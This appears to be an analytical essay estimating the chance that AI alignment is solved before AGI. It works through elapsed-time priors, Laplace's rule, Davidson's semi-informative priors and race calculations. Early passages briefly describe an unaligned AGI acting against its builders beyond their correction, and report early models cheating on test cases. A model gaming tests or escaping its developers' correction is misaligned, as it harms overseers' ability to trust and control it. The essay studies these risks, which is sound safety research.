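# Estimating the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives, using elapsed-time priors

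## The question and the tools needed to answer it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Researchers have wanted to build AGI since the field began, and the largest AI companies now pursue it openly. Alignment research is younger and has far fewer people in it.

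Nobody knows when alignment will be solved or when AGI will arrive. The order matters, because an AGI that arrives before anyone can align it might act against the people who built it, and they would have no reliable way to correct it. The question is how likely it is that alignment will be solved first. We call this the solved-first probability.

One way to estimate the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives relies mostly on elapsed time. People have tried to solve alignment for some years without success, and how long they have tried is evidence about how much longer it will take. An elapsed-time prior is a probability distribution over when something will happen, based only on how long it has gone without happening. A prior represents what one believes before more specific evidence comes in. This method is crude, and better evidence should change its estimates.

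The alignment researcher Leo Gao describes capabilities research and alignment research as a race. Capabilities research, which makes AI more able, finishes when someone builds an AGI that could cause an existential catastrophe, and alignment research finishes when people know how to align such a system. Gao starts from distributions over how difficult each problem is, considers how much effort people put into each, and concludes that there is a "worryingly large chance" that alignment will not be ready in time. He says he has little confidence in the model.

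In this picture, humanity loses if AGI arrives before alignment is solved. If alignment is solved first, it must still improve in proportion to capabilities afterwards, or the failure comes later. *leogao's shortform*, a running page of comments, describes how that could happen even if today's systems are mostly aligned. An AGI builds and aligns its successor, the successor does the same, and so on towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. At some point a system can build its successor but cannot align it, because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities, and increasingly so as the systems improve. The argument depends heavily on that claim about verification. Anyone who expects good measurements of alignment at every level of ability has less reason to expect this failure.

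The solved-first probability is only the chance that alignment is solved before AGI arrives, so a value of 40% would not mean a 40% chance that things go well.

### What counts as solved, and what counts as arrival

In this report, AGI arrives when an AI system can first do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Alignment is solved when a method is known and ready to use that makes AI systems at least as capable as AGI reliably pursue what their developers intend. Gao's capability threshold is slightly different, since a system could be dangerous while still too expensive to meet the cost condition. The two thresholds are probably close together, but for anyone who thinks danger comes well before AGI, the estimated probability that alignment is solved first is too high.

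Each definition assigns a single date to a gradual process. General intelligence combines several properties, including autonomy, breadth and competence, and an AI system can have some without the others. It may be highly capable in a narrow field, or broad but in need of constant supervision. Cost also falls on its own schedule. Two careful observers could therefore agree on every fact about the systems and still date the arrival of AGI years apart.

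Alignment is even less clear-cut. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its author's intuitions rather than measurements, describes models that improve on several measures of alignment as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. On that view, alignment is a matter of degree, and what matters is the gap between the current level and the level needed. This also explains how *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, can call most current language models "pretty well aligned" while its title describes the problem as a whole as unsolved.

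Even hopeful researchers do not claim that alignment is solved. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) showed worrying behaviour such as cheating on test cases. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI likewise committed to keep seeking technical solutions to alignment. It is therefore reasonable to treat solving alignment as an event that has not yet happened.

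The estimate also depends on what counts as solving alignment. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a very high bar, requiring people to build superintelligent agents, become able to get their main benefits safely, and avoid losing control. He adds that people could escape failure without a solution, either by avoiding the problem and not building such agents, or by handling it and using them only in restricted ways. These routes complicate Gao's picture, because people might still escape failure if AGI arrives before alignment is solved.

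The word "ready" is also awkward, because if alignment is solved before AGI arrives, nobody can yet have tried the solution on an AGI. Researchers could think they have a working method when they don't, or have one without knowing it, and the date they first had one may be clear only afterwards. The mathematics below assumes that there is a definite date, whether or not anyone can recognise it at the time.

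### Hazard and survival

Statisticians who study lifespans describe an uncertain date with two functions. The survival function is the probability that the event has still not happened after a further time t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year that begins without it, the probability that it has still not happened is 90% after one year, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. The chance that it happens in the third year, as seen from today, is 8.1%, which is 10% of the remaining 81%. The hazard rate in the third year, which is easy to confuse with that 8.1%, is still 10%, because it is the chance that the event happens in that year given that it didn't happen in the first two.

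Treating time as continuous is more realistic than using yearly steps, and the maths is neater. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that survival decays exponentially with the area under the hazard curve, so with a constant hazard rate k, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−kt). A rate of 10% a year leaves a 74.1% chance of no event after three years. This is slightly more than the 72.9% above because a continuous rate of 10% gives a 9.5% chance of the event over a whole year. The same rule works when the rate changes. If the hazard is 5% a year for five years and 15% a year for the next five, the area is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so survival after ten years is e^(−1), or 36.8%, the same as with a steady 10%.

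If the hazard is constant, as it is for radioactive atoms, the expected remaining wait does not depend on the time already spent waiting. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) contrasts these atoms with people, whose hazard rises with age, and with technologies, whose hazard falls the longer they have been around. Choosing a prior mainly means choosing which of these patterns suits an unsolved research problem.

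### The chance that one date comes before the other

With these two functions the race becomes a sum. For each moment t, take the chance that the alignment solution comes at t, multiply it by the chance that AGI has not arrived by t, and add up the products over all t:

solved-first probability = ∫ p(t) · s(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

Here p(t) is the probability density of the alignment date and s(t) is the survival function of AGI arrival. Multiplying them is valid only if the two dates are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change our estimate of the other. Shared causes, such as AI tools that speed up both kinds of research, would make the dates dependent.

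The same sum can run over the date of AGI arrival instead. For each possible date, we find the probability that alignment has already been solved. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026), a statistics paper, gives the sum in this form for an engineering problem, the probability that a component's strength exceeds the stress on it. Both forms give the same answer, so the choice between them depends on which distribution is easier to write down.

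To illustrate the method with invented rates, suppose alignment has a 5% chance of being solved in each year that begins without a solution, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it.

| Year | Chance that the alignment solution comes in this year | Chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of the year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 90.0% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 4.75% | 81.0% | 3.85% |
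| 3 | 4.51% | 72.9% | 3.29% |
| 4 | 4.29% | 65.6% | 2.81% |
| 5 | 4.07% | 59.0% | 2.40% |

The first five products add up to 16.9%, and the whole endless series to 31.0%. In a further 3.4% of cases both events fall in the same year, and yearly steps cannot order them. Monthly steps shrink the ties and raise the total to 33.1%. In continuous time the ties vanish, and with constant rates a for alignment and g for AGI the integral has a simple solution:

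solved-first probability = a / (a + g)

With 5% and 10%, this is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013), a recorded probability lesson, derives the same ratio without an integral. It treats each waiting time as the wait for the first arrival in a random stream, then merges the streams. Arrivals in the merged stream come at the combined rate, and the chance that the first one belongs to a given stream is that stream's share of the combined rate.

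The odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 0.5% and 1% also give one third, and slowing both kinds of research by the same factor changes the dates but not the odds. At a rate of 5%, the average wait for the alignment solution, taken alone, is 20 years. In the cases where alignment comes first, the merged stream gives an average wait of only 1 / 0.15, or 6.7 years, because a solution that takes 20 years usually comes after AGI.

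The rates a and g are hard to estimate. Nobody has seen either event happen, so there is no past frequency to calculate them from.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Estimating the chance of something that has never happened is an old problem. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn holding an unknown mixture of black and white. He treated every possible mixture as equally likely at the start, then updated on each draw. After T draws, of which S were successes (black balls, say), the probability of success on the next draw is

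(S + 1) / (T + 2)

After eight white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 10. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observations, and the imaginary success keeps the estimate above zero even if the event has not yet occurred. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that, after T failures and no success, the probability of t more failures is (T + 1) / (T + t + 1).

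Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how long a trial is, and research time, unlike draws from an urn, has no natural unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with an invented region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada, the chief seismologist, counts the decade as one trial, so the rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade and a 2/3 chance of none. Her assistant Byron applies the same rule to the same evidence but counts ten yearly trials. He multiplies 11/12 by 12/13 and so on up to 20/21, which gives an 11/21, or 52.4%, chance that the next decade is quiet.

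Ada and Byron disagree because they assumed different things before looking at any data. Both start from the seemingly neutral assumption that a trial is as likely to succeed as to fail, but Ada's trials last a decade and Byron's last a year. Ada therefore gives a 1/2 chance that the first decade passes without success, while Byron, over ten yearly trials, gives 1/11. A rule for forecasting research should not depend on whether the forecaster counts in years or decades.

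Sevilla and Erdil repair the rule by cutting time ever more finely, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Divide the ten quiet years into N equal pieces and treat each as a trial. The chance of ten more quiet years is then (N + 1) / (2N + 1). For N = 1 this is Ada's 2/3, for N = 10 it is Byron's 11/21, and for monthly pieces it is 121/241, or 50.2%. As N grows the answer settles at 1/2. For any elapsed time T and any further time t, the same limit gives the time-invariant Laplace's rule:

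chance of no success in the next t years = T / (T + t)

Only the ratio of t to T appears in the result, so the unit of time drops out.

They also derive the formula another way. They assume that successes arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and choose a prior for that rate that stays the same when the unit of time changes. The density of such a prior must be proportional to one over the rate. With at least one observed success, this prior gives sensible forecasts. With none, it gives the absurd result that the event is certain not to happen over any further period. Adding one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does implicitly, fixes this and gives T / (T + t). The agreement between the two derivations is reassuring, but both assume the imaginary success, which no observation supports.

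### What the rule implies

Setting T / (T + t) equal to one half gives t = T, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. If we count alignment research from 2000, 26 years have passed without a solution by 2026, and the formula gives an even chance that the wait lasts at least another 26 years, until 2052. The chance that it lasts more than another 52 years is one third. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, so medians and probabilities are the figures to use with this rule.

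The hazard rate after t more years of failure is 1 / (T + t). For alignment, if we count from 2000, it is 1/26 today, about 3.8% a year, and after 26 more years of failure it would be half that. This is the Lindy effect, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have more time left.

The hazard can fall even if the problem is not getting harder. Ord illustrates this with a radioactive isotope whose decay rate is constant but unknown. The longer an atom survives, the more weight an observer should shift from high rates to low ones, so the observer's average estimate of the rate falls. Similarly, each year without an alignment solution is evidence against the problem being easy, whatever progress researchers made that year.

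Much of Ord's analysis still holds if the hazard rises over time, as it may because research accumulates. If the hazard grows as a power of time and only its scale is unknown, the distribution of waiting times keeps a long tail, though a thinner one. For a hazard proportional to time, calculating from Ord's result gives a chance of no success of roughly the square of T / (T + t). The median wait after 26 years is then about 11 years, compared with 26 under a constant hazard, and it still lengthens as failures accumulate. If the hazard grows exponentially, however, as it does for people in old age, this lengthening disappears and elapsed time becomes a poor guide. The effect also weakens if one can rule out very low rates, that is, if one is sure that the problem is not close to impossible.

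Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule has weaknesses. The imaginary success makes low rates unlikely, so the rule is too optimistic about problems that were clearly going to take a long time. After one year of work on any problem, it gives an even chance of success within the next year. The choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but the difference shrinks slowly. In their example of large earthquakes in Chile, three past events yield a 37.8% chance of 7.5 years without another one under the unit-free prior, and 24% under Laplace's rule applied by the month. With fourteen events, and Laplace's rule applied by the year, the figures are 44.4% and 39.5%. The choice matters most when there are no past events, as with alignment and AGI. Sevilla and Erdil recommend semi-informative priors, which set the starting odds from comparable past projects, where such information exists.

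The formula also assumes that success is possible. Because T / (T + t) approaches zero as t grows, the formula implies that alignment is certain to be solved eventually. Anyone who thinks there may be no solution should scale down its probabilities of success accordingly.

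## Racing two elapsed-time priors

People have worked on both alignment and AGI for years without success, so the time-invariant Laplace's rule can give a probability distribution for when each will be achieved. The calculation assumes the two dates are independent, which makes it simpler but is probably false.

### The formula

Suppose people have worked on alignment for a years and on AGI for b years. Under the rule, the chance that nobody has solved alignment after another t years is a / (a + t), and the chance that AGI has not arrived is b / (b + t). The race also needs the probability density of the alignment date, which is how fast a / (a + t) falls at time t. That works out as a / (a + t)². The integral for the race then becomes

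solved-first probability = ∫ [a / (a + t)²] · [b / (b + t)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity

If a and b differ, the fraction splits into pieces that are easier to integrate:

1 / [(a + t)² (b + t)] = 1 / [(b − a)(a + t)²] − [1 / (a + t) − 1 / (b + t)] / (b − a)²

Over all future time, 1 / (a + t)² integrates to 1/a. The difference 1 / (a + t) − 1 / (b + t) integrates to ln(b/a), because it is the slope of ln[(a + t) / (b + t)], which climbs from ln(a/b) today to zero in the far future. Putting these together and multiplying by ab gives

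solved-first probability = b / (b − a) − ab · ln(b/a) / (b − a)²

This calculation uses Sevilla and Erdil's rule to race two events, though they apply it only to one event at a time.

When a = b the formula divides by zero, but the original integrand becomes a² / (a + t)³, which integrates to exactly one half. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two ages. With r = b/a, the formula becomes r / (r − 1) − r · ln r / (r − 1)². If AGI has been an open problem twice as long as alignment, the probability that alignment is solved first is 61%, and if ten times as long, 83%. Swapping a and b gives the chance that AGI arrives first.

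### When did the clocks start?

Most accounts date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Davidson (2021) also counts from 1956 in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, on the grounds that building AGI has been a central aim of the field from the beginning. So b = 70 in late 2026.

Alignment has no such founding event. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the problem to a much wider audience, from 2014. The formula gives these results:

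| Alignment counted from | Years open by 2026 | Alignment hazard rate today | Solved-first probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 (Wiener's warning) | 66 | 1.5% a year | 51% |
| 2000 (Singularity Institute) | 26 | 3.8% a year | 66% |
| 2014 (*Superintelligence*) | 12 | 8.3% a year | 77% |

The choice of start date changes the answer by 26 percentage points, so it should follow a principle. Davidson argues that the clock should start when a new regime begins, such that failure before then is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. By that standard, 1960 is too early for alignment, since almost nobody worked on the problem for decades after Wiener raised it. The year 2000 is also questionable, because the Singularity Institute first set out to hasten AI and turned to its dangers over the next few years. Counting from 2005 instead would give 69%.

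If the early decades of alignment are discounted because nobody was seriously trying, the AGI clock may also need a later start, since AI researchers in 1956 may not have been seriously trying to build AGI, given the machines they had. Davidson considers a start in 2000, roughly when computing power to match the human brain became affordable on some estimates. He gives that date 15% of the weight in his central case and 80% in his most aggressive one. If both clocks start in 2000, alignment has a 50% chance of being solved first. If the alignment clock starts in 2014 instead, the chance is 63%.

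With alignment counted from 2000 and AGI from 1956, there is a 44% chance that alignment is solved by 2052 and before AGI arrives, a 19% chance that AGI arrives by 2052 and before alignment is solved, and a little over a third that neither happens by then. If neither happens, the probability that alignment is solved first drops from 66% to 60%, because alignment's age would be 52 and AGI's 96, a smaller ratio than today's. The rule also gives AGI an even chance of arriving only by 2096, far later than most current forecasts.

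### Why the younger problem has better odds

With alignment counted from 2000, today's hazard rates are 3.8% a year for alignment and 1.4% for AGI. If these rates stayed fixed, alignment would have a 73% chance of coming first. The race formula gives 66% because alignment is the younger problem, so its hazard rate falls faster. After another 26 years with neither achieved, the rates would be 1.9% and 1.0%.

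Nobody has solved either problem, so both hazard rates come entirely from the imaginary success that the rule adds. Alignment gets the higher rate because the rule divides this success by 26 instead of 70. It's unclear whether this gives us any information about alignment.

Seventy years of failure are good evidence that AGI is not easy. The evidence against an easy alignment problem is weaker only because there has been less time to collect it, yet the race formula treats this lack of evidence as a sign that alignment is easier. It would give any question first posed a year ago a 95% chance of being answered before AGI arrives, whatever the question is.

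How much of alignment's advantage is real depends on how much we already know about the difficulty of both problems. If we knew both hazard rates and they were constant, age would not matter. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of an excited atom with a known average lifetime of 20 minutes, found 15 minutes after it was excited. It has a 5% chance of staying excited for another hour, the same as a newly excited atom, whereas a forecast from its age alone gives 20%.

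Alignment and AGI lie somewhere between that atom and total ignorance. Suppose we were sure that neither problem has a hazard above 1% a year, and thought every lower rate equally likely at the start. Updating on 26 years of failure for alignment and 70 for AGI would then give average rates of 0.48% and 0.44% a year, and a probability of about 52% that alignment is solved first. The estimate falls from 66% to 52% mostly because this prior excludes very high rates for alignment. Someone who thinks alignment might have a hazard of 10% a year should keep those rates in the prior.

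The rule is equivalent to giving each problem's unknown hazard rate an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, where T is the number of years the problem has been open. For any pair of rates, alignment's chance of coming first is its rate divided by their sum. The 66% estimate, which assumes total ignorance about how hard either problem is, is the average of these chances. The middle half of them runs from 47% to 89%, so a modest amount of information about either problem's difficulty could change the estimate a lot.

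Mathematical conjectures offer a partial test of whether a problem's age affects its chance of being solved, because the record usually shows when each conjecture was stated and when, if ever, it was settled. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examines 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled. It simulates catalogues of conjectures, with new ones appearing at a rate that grows by 2% a year, to find which waiting-time distributions reproduce the real data. A constant hazard of about 1% a year fitted slightly better than distributions with longer tails. If that is right, a conjecture stated last year is as likely to be settled next year as one that has stood for a century.

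But the difference in fit was not significant, and Hisano and Sornette say they have too little data to choose between the models. Their list also probably omits many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades, since a conjecture tends to become famous by going unproved for a long time. Those quick successes would be the main evidence for a hazard that starts high and then falls. To limit the problem, they fitted their models only to waits of at least 20 years, which leaves out the ages that matter most for alignment. I would not put much weight on the result in either direction.

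### The imaginary success

Davidson mainly objects that Laplace's rule starts out far too optimistic. With one trial per year, it implies a 50% chance of achieving AGI in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within ten years. He points out that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that people already knew this in 1956. Because the rule starts out too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after updating on the failures since then.

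The time-invariant version is also too optimistic early on, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast. Their warning applies here because we count alignment from 2014 and then run the race for many decades. This is a reason to trust the 77% least of the three figures in the table.

They still defend the rule as a quick estimate that spares the forecaster a series of difficult judgements, but say it is no substitute for careful analysis. They also derive it from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. This gives some reason to think the imaginary success is more than an ad hoc fix, though the derivation assumes that success will come eventually.

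The objection affects the estimated dates more than the probability that alignment is solved first. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds half an imaginary success instead of a whole one. Using it for both problems triples the median wait, from 26 years to 78 for alignment and from 70 years to 210 for AGI. The probability that alignment is solved first falls only from 66% to 62%, because both waits get longer. That probability is much more sensitive to a correction based on what people knew about the difficulty of each problem before they started. Davidson makes that kind of correction by choosing a first-trial probability.

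A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a post explaining Davidson's framework, rejects that repair too, doubting that a "first trial" of AGI research is clearly defined, let alone that it has a sensible probability. The time-invariant rule avoids this objection because it has no trials, but it does so by leaving out the information Davidson wants to add.

### Comparable cases

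The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route. If we come across something at no special moment, we are equally likely to be at any point in its life, so there is an even chance that at least half of that life is still to come. Gott tested the method on 44 plays running in New York in 1993. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within Gott's 95% intervals. Of 313 world leaders in power on the same date, 94% left office within theirs. The method did well, but its intervals for the remaining life were very wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it.

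Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, replies that Gott's argument holds only for something whose age we don't know. Once we learn the age, the forecast depends on our prior over total lifespans, and Gott's formula follows only if that prior has no time scale. For most things we know a time scale. For example, the formula implies that a one-month-old baby has a 2.5% chance of dying within a day. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

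Defenders of the rule can say that nobody has data on how long research problems stay unsolved. Davidson compares the naive use of Laplace's rule to forecasting how long a building will stand while ignoring every other building. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* answers that the naive forecast would be wrong but reasonable for someone who had never seen a building, since any other method would do as badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* likewise recommends the Lindy effect as the default "in conditions of true ignorance".

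Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that there is little evidence yet to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme, and treats something close to P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, as possible. In Transformer, by contrast, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso explains that he left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's commitment to the first landing, and P versus NP has been open since 1971, so a forecaster who finds either comparison fitting already knows more about alignment's time scale than the rule assumes.

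Ord adds a warning that applies even to forecasters who know only how long something has lasted. If we guess every year that it will last as long again as it already has, half of our guesses over its whole life will be too long and half too short. Those in the second half of its life will all be too long, by more each year. If we counted from 1956 and AGI arrived in 2032, every guess after 1994 would have been too long, and the guess made in 2031 would have been another 75 years. Someone who guesses this way is therefore most confident that AGI is far off, and so most likely to overrate alignment's chances, just before AGI arrives.

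### A constant chance of success

The rule also assumes that each year of work has the same chance of success, which Davidson agrees is unrealistic. Letting this chance, or hazard, grow over time changes the result little if it grows in the same way for both problems. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, with an unknown scale for each problem, the probability that alignment is solved before AGI arrives is 69%, compared with 66% if the hazard is constant.

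A problem's age matters more if a solution needs several steps in order, because then a young problem is unlikely to be on its last step. Suppose that each of two problems needs two steps, and that each step has a 10% chance per year once the previous one is done. The hazard of a complete solution starts at zero and reaches 5.5% a year after 12 years of work without a solution, 7.2% after 26 and 8.8% after 70, so the older problem has the better odds.

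Davidson replies that sequential models end up close to his simpler one. He built several in which AGI requires a series of steps, without assuming how many remained in 2020. The chance of success in the next year started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades, it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. He tried only a few kinds of sequential model and says his argument is not conclusive. It also supports using the simpler model more for AGI, after 70 years of work, than for alignment, which at 12 or 26 years old may still be in the early period where the models differ most.

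## Adding information about how hard each problem is

Laplace's rule gives too high a chance of early success, so Davidson starts from an estimate of how hard the problem looked before anyone tried, then lowers the chance of success with each year of failure. The result, which he calls a semi-informative prior, uses a little outside information, such as how long comparable projects took, but nothing about how AI systems work or how good they have become. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived.

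He applied the framework only to AGI. Extending it to alignment and estimating which comes first takes further calculation, and the results are not his findings.

### The four inputs

The framework requires a definition of a trial, initially one calendar year, and a start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time. It also requires the first-trial probability p, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and a number of virtual successes, which determines how quickly failures lower the chance of success in later trials.

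Virtual successes are the imaginary successes of Laplace's rule under another name. Suppose that a forecaster's opinion before any trial amounts to having watched one success and f failures. The chance that the first trial succeeds is then p = 1 / (1 + f). Laplace's rule has f = 1 and so p = 1/2, while p = 1/300 corresponds to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Each real failure adds one to the failures, so after n of them

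chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1 + f + n) = 1 / (1/p + n)

If p, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/2, the 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 cut the chance for the next year to 1/66. If p is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/364, because 64 years without success is weak evidence against a problem that was already expected to take much longer.

The chance that the next trial fails is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n), and the chance that the one after it also fails is (1/p + n) / (1/p + n + 1). When we multiply the two, the term 1/p + n cancels. The same thing happens at every further step, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain:

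chance of no success in the next m trials = (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n − 1 + m)

This is T / (T + t) again, with 1/p + n − 1 in place of T. When p is small, the −1 makes no practical difference, so we can use 1/p + n, which we call the effective age. A new problem with a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same prospects as the time-invariant rule gives a problem that people have failed to solve for 300 years. The race formula stays the same, with effective ages in place of real ones.

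### How Davidson chose his numbers

Davidson found that the first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input, and he estimated it from four groups of comparable cases. He considers the most informative group to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he cautiously infers a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives about 1/50.

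Two other groups set upper limits on p. If AGI would transform work and society, its yearly chance should be lower than the chance that any such technology appears in that year. Assuming history contains two such events, he gets a p below 1/130. Scientists were also trying to build several other transformative technologies in 2020, and a p much above 1/100 for each would imply more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable. The last group is notable mathematical conjectures, and AI Impacts, a research project, found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This group has the best data, but he thinks proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

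He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all four arguments fairly weak. With calendar-year trials, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Other kinds of trial give higher probabilities. His central estimate, which averages over the different kinds of trial and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and 20% by 2100.

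Those figures date from 2021. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The framework doesn't account for how close AI has come to AGI, so with calendar-year trials, a year of rapid progress without AGI lowers the estimate as much as a year of no progress.

### The race with the same odds for both

Suppose that p is 1/300 for both problems, and that we count elapsed time from 2014 for alignment and 1956 for AGI. The effective ages are 300 + 12 = 312 and 300 + 70 = 370. Their ratio is 1.19, compared with 5.8 for the real ages, and the probability that alignment is solved first falls from 77% to 53%. Alignment is still slightly more likely to come first because it has gone unsolved for 58 fewer years, but that difference is small compared with 300.

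| First-trial probability for both | Effective age of alignment | Effective age of AGI | Solved-first probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (time-invariant rule) | 12 | 70 | 77% |
| 1/50 | 62 | 120 | 61% |
| 1/100 | 112 | 170 | 57% |
| 1/300 | 312 | 370 | 53% |
| 1/1000 | 1,012 | 1,070 | 51% |

*grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines* gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, p, but that is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials. Mistakenly using 4% for p in the race would give 65%.

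The start date of alignment research now matters much less. Counting from 1960, 2000 or 2014 gives 50%, 52% or 53%, a range of about 3 points, compared with 26 under the time-invariant rule. Halving the number of virtual successes to 0.5, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, gives 54%.

The 53% is an average of the chances implied by many possible pairs of hazard rates. The middle half of those chances runs from 28% to 78%, which is no narrower than the spread under the time-invariant rule. Giving both problems the same p reflects a view about how long each will take, but not about which is easier. More virtual successes would narrow the spread, because they express more confidence in p. With ten for each problem, the middle half would run from about 43% to 58%. But Davidson thinks ten is too many. With ten, someone who started at 1/100 and then saw 100 years of failure would lower their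 estimate only to 1/110, which makes sense only for a forecaster who already has evidence from many very similar cases.

The dates behind the 53% are also far in the future. With these effective ages, there is an 86% chance that neither event happens by 2052, and a 50% chance that neither happens in the next 140 years.

### Different odds for alignment

Alignment and AGI need not be equally hard. If p stays at 1/300 for AGI and changes only for alignment, the race gives these results:

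| First-trial probability for alignment | Effective age of alignment | Solved-first probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 62 | 77% |
| 1/100 | 112 | 69% |
| 1/300 | 312 | 53% |
| 1/1000 | 1,012 | 34% |
| 1/3000 | 3,012 | 19% |

A forecaster has to think alignment was six times as likely as AGI to succeed in its first year to reach the 77% given by the time-invariant rule. Davidson says people could reasonably differ from his AGI estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction. Varying the alignment estimate alone by a factor of three in either direction moves the solved-first probability between about 35% and 69%.

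Some of his reference classes suggest a higher p for alignment. If solving alignment is like proving a notable conjecture, then p is about 1/170 and alignment comes first 62% of the time. The ceiling he derives from transformative technologies also applies less to alignment, since a method for controlling AI would not by itself transform the economy. But his main reason for giving AGI a p as high as 1/300 is that a serious, well-funded field is trying to build it and most experts consider it feasible. Humans also show that general intelligence is possible. The alignment field has been much smaller, and we have no example of a system as capable as AGI that reliably pursues what its developers intend. I think the reasons for a lower p are somewhat stronger, but I can't derive a number from either set.

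Alignment may also need several separate results. Davidson models AGI as a set of independent parts, and his forecasts fall sharply if several parts definitely remain. Assuming each part starts with Laplace's odds and has gone 64 years without success, he gets a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

Suppose alignment still needs two independent breakthroughs, each with the same effective age as AGI. The three dates then have identical distributions, and alignment comes first only if AGI is last, which has a probability of 1/3. With three breakthroughs missing, the probability is 1/4. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that solving 997 of a problem's 1,000 parts gives no evidence about whether the last three are easy. If AGI also needs several more breakthroughs, alignment's chances go back up.

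### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar-year trials treat a year with ten researchers the same as a year with ten thousand. To account for effort, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on the problem so far. He bases this on a standard economic model of research, in which each such increase improves the technology by a fixed percentage. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

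To convert years to trials, he assumes that the calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown at about 11% a year over two decades. Dividing the logarithm of 1.11 by the logarithm of 1.043 gives 2.48, so he counts each year of AI research as 2.48 ordinary years. This raises his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

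In the race, faster growth shrinks only the imaginary part of the effective age. If each calendar year counts as k ordinary years, the effective age in calendar years is 1/(kp) + n. For AGI with 11% growth, that is 121 + 70 = 191. For alignment counted from 2014, the answer depends on how fast the field has grown. The growth rates below are illustrations, not measurements:

| Yearly growth of alignment research | Effective age of alignment | Solved-first probability |
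|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 312 | 42% |
| 11% | 133 | 56% |
| 21% | 78 | 64% |

Only the growth rate matters here, so a field of 100 people growing at 11% a year gets as many trials as a field of 100,000 growing at the same rate. This suits someone who doesn't know how much effort a problem needs even to within a factor of a thousand, but not someone who thinks alignment needs a certain number of people before it can succeed at all. Davidson rejects counting every researcher-year as a trial because, in an exponentially growing field, this concentrates the probability of success in a short period, and after a thousand years of failure it would still give the next year just as high a chance of success.

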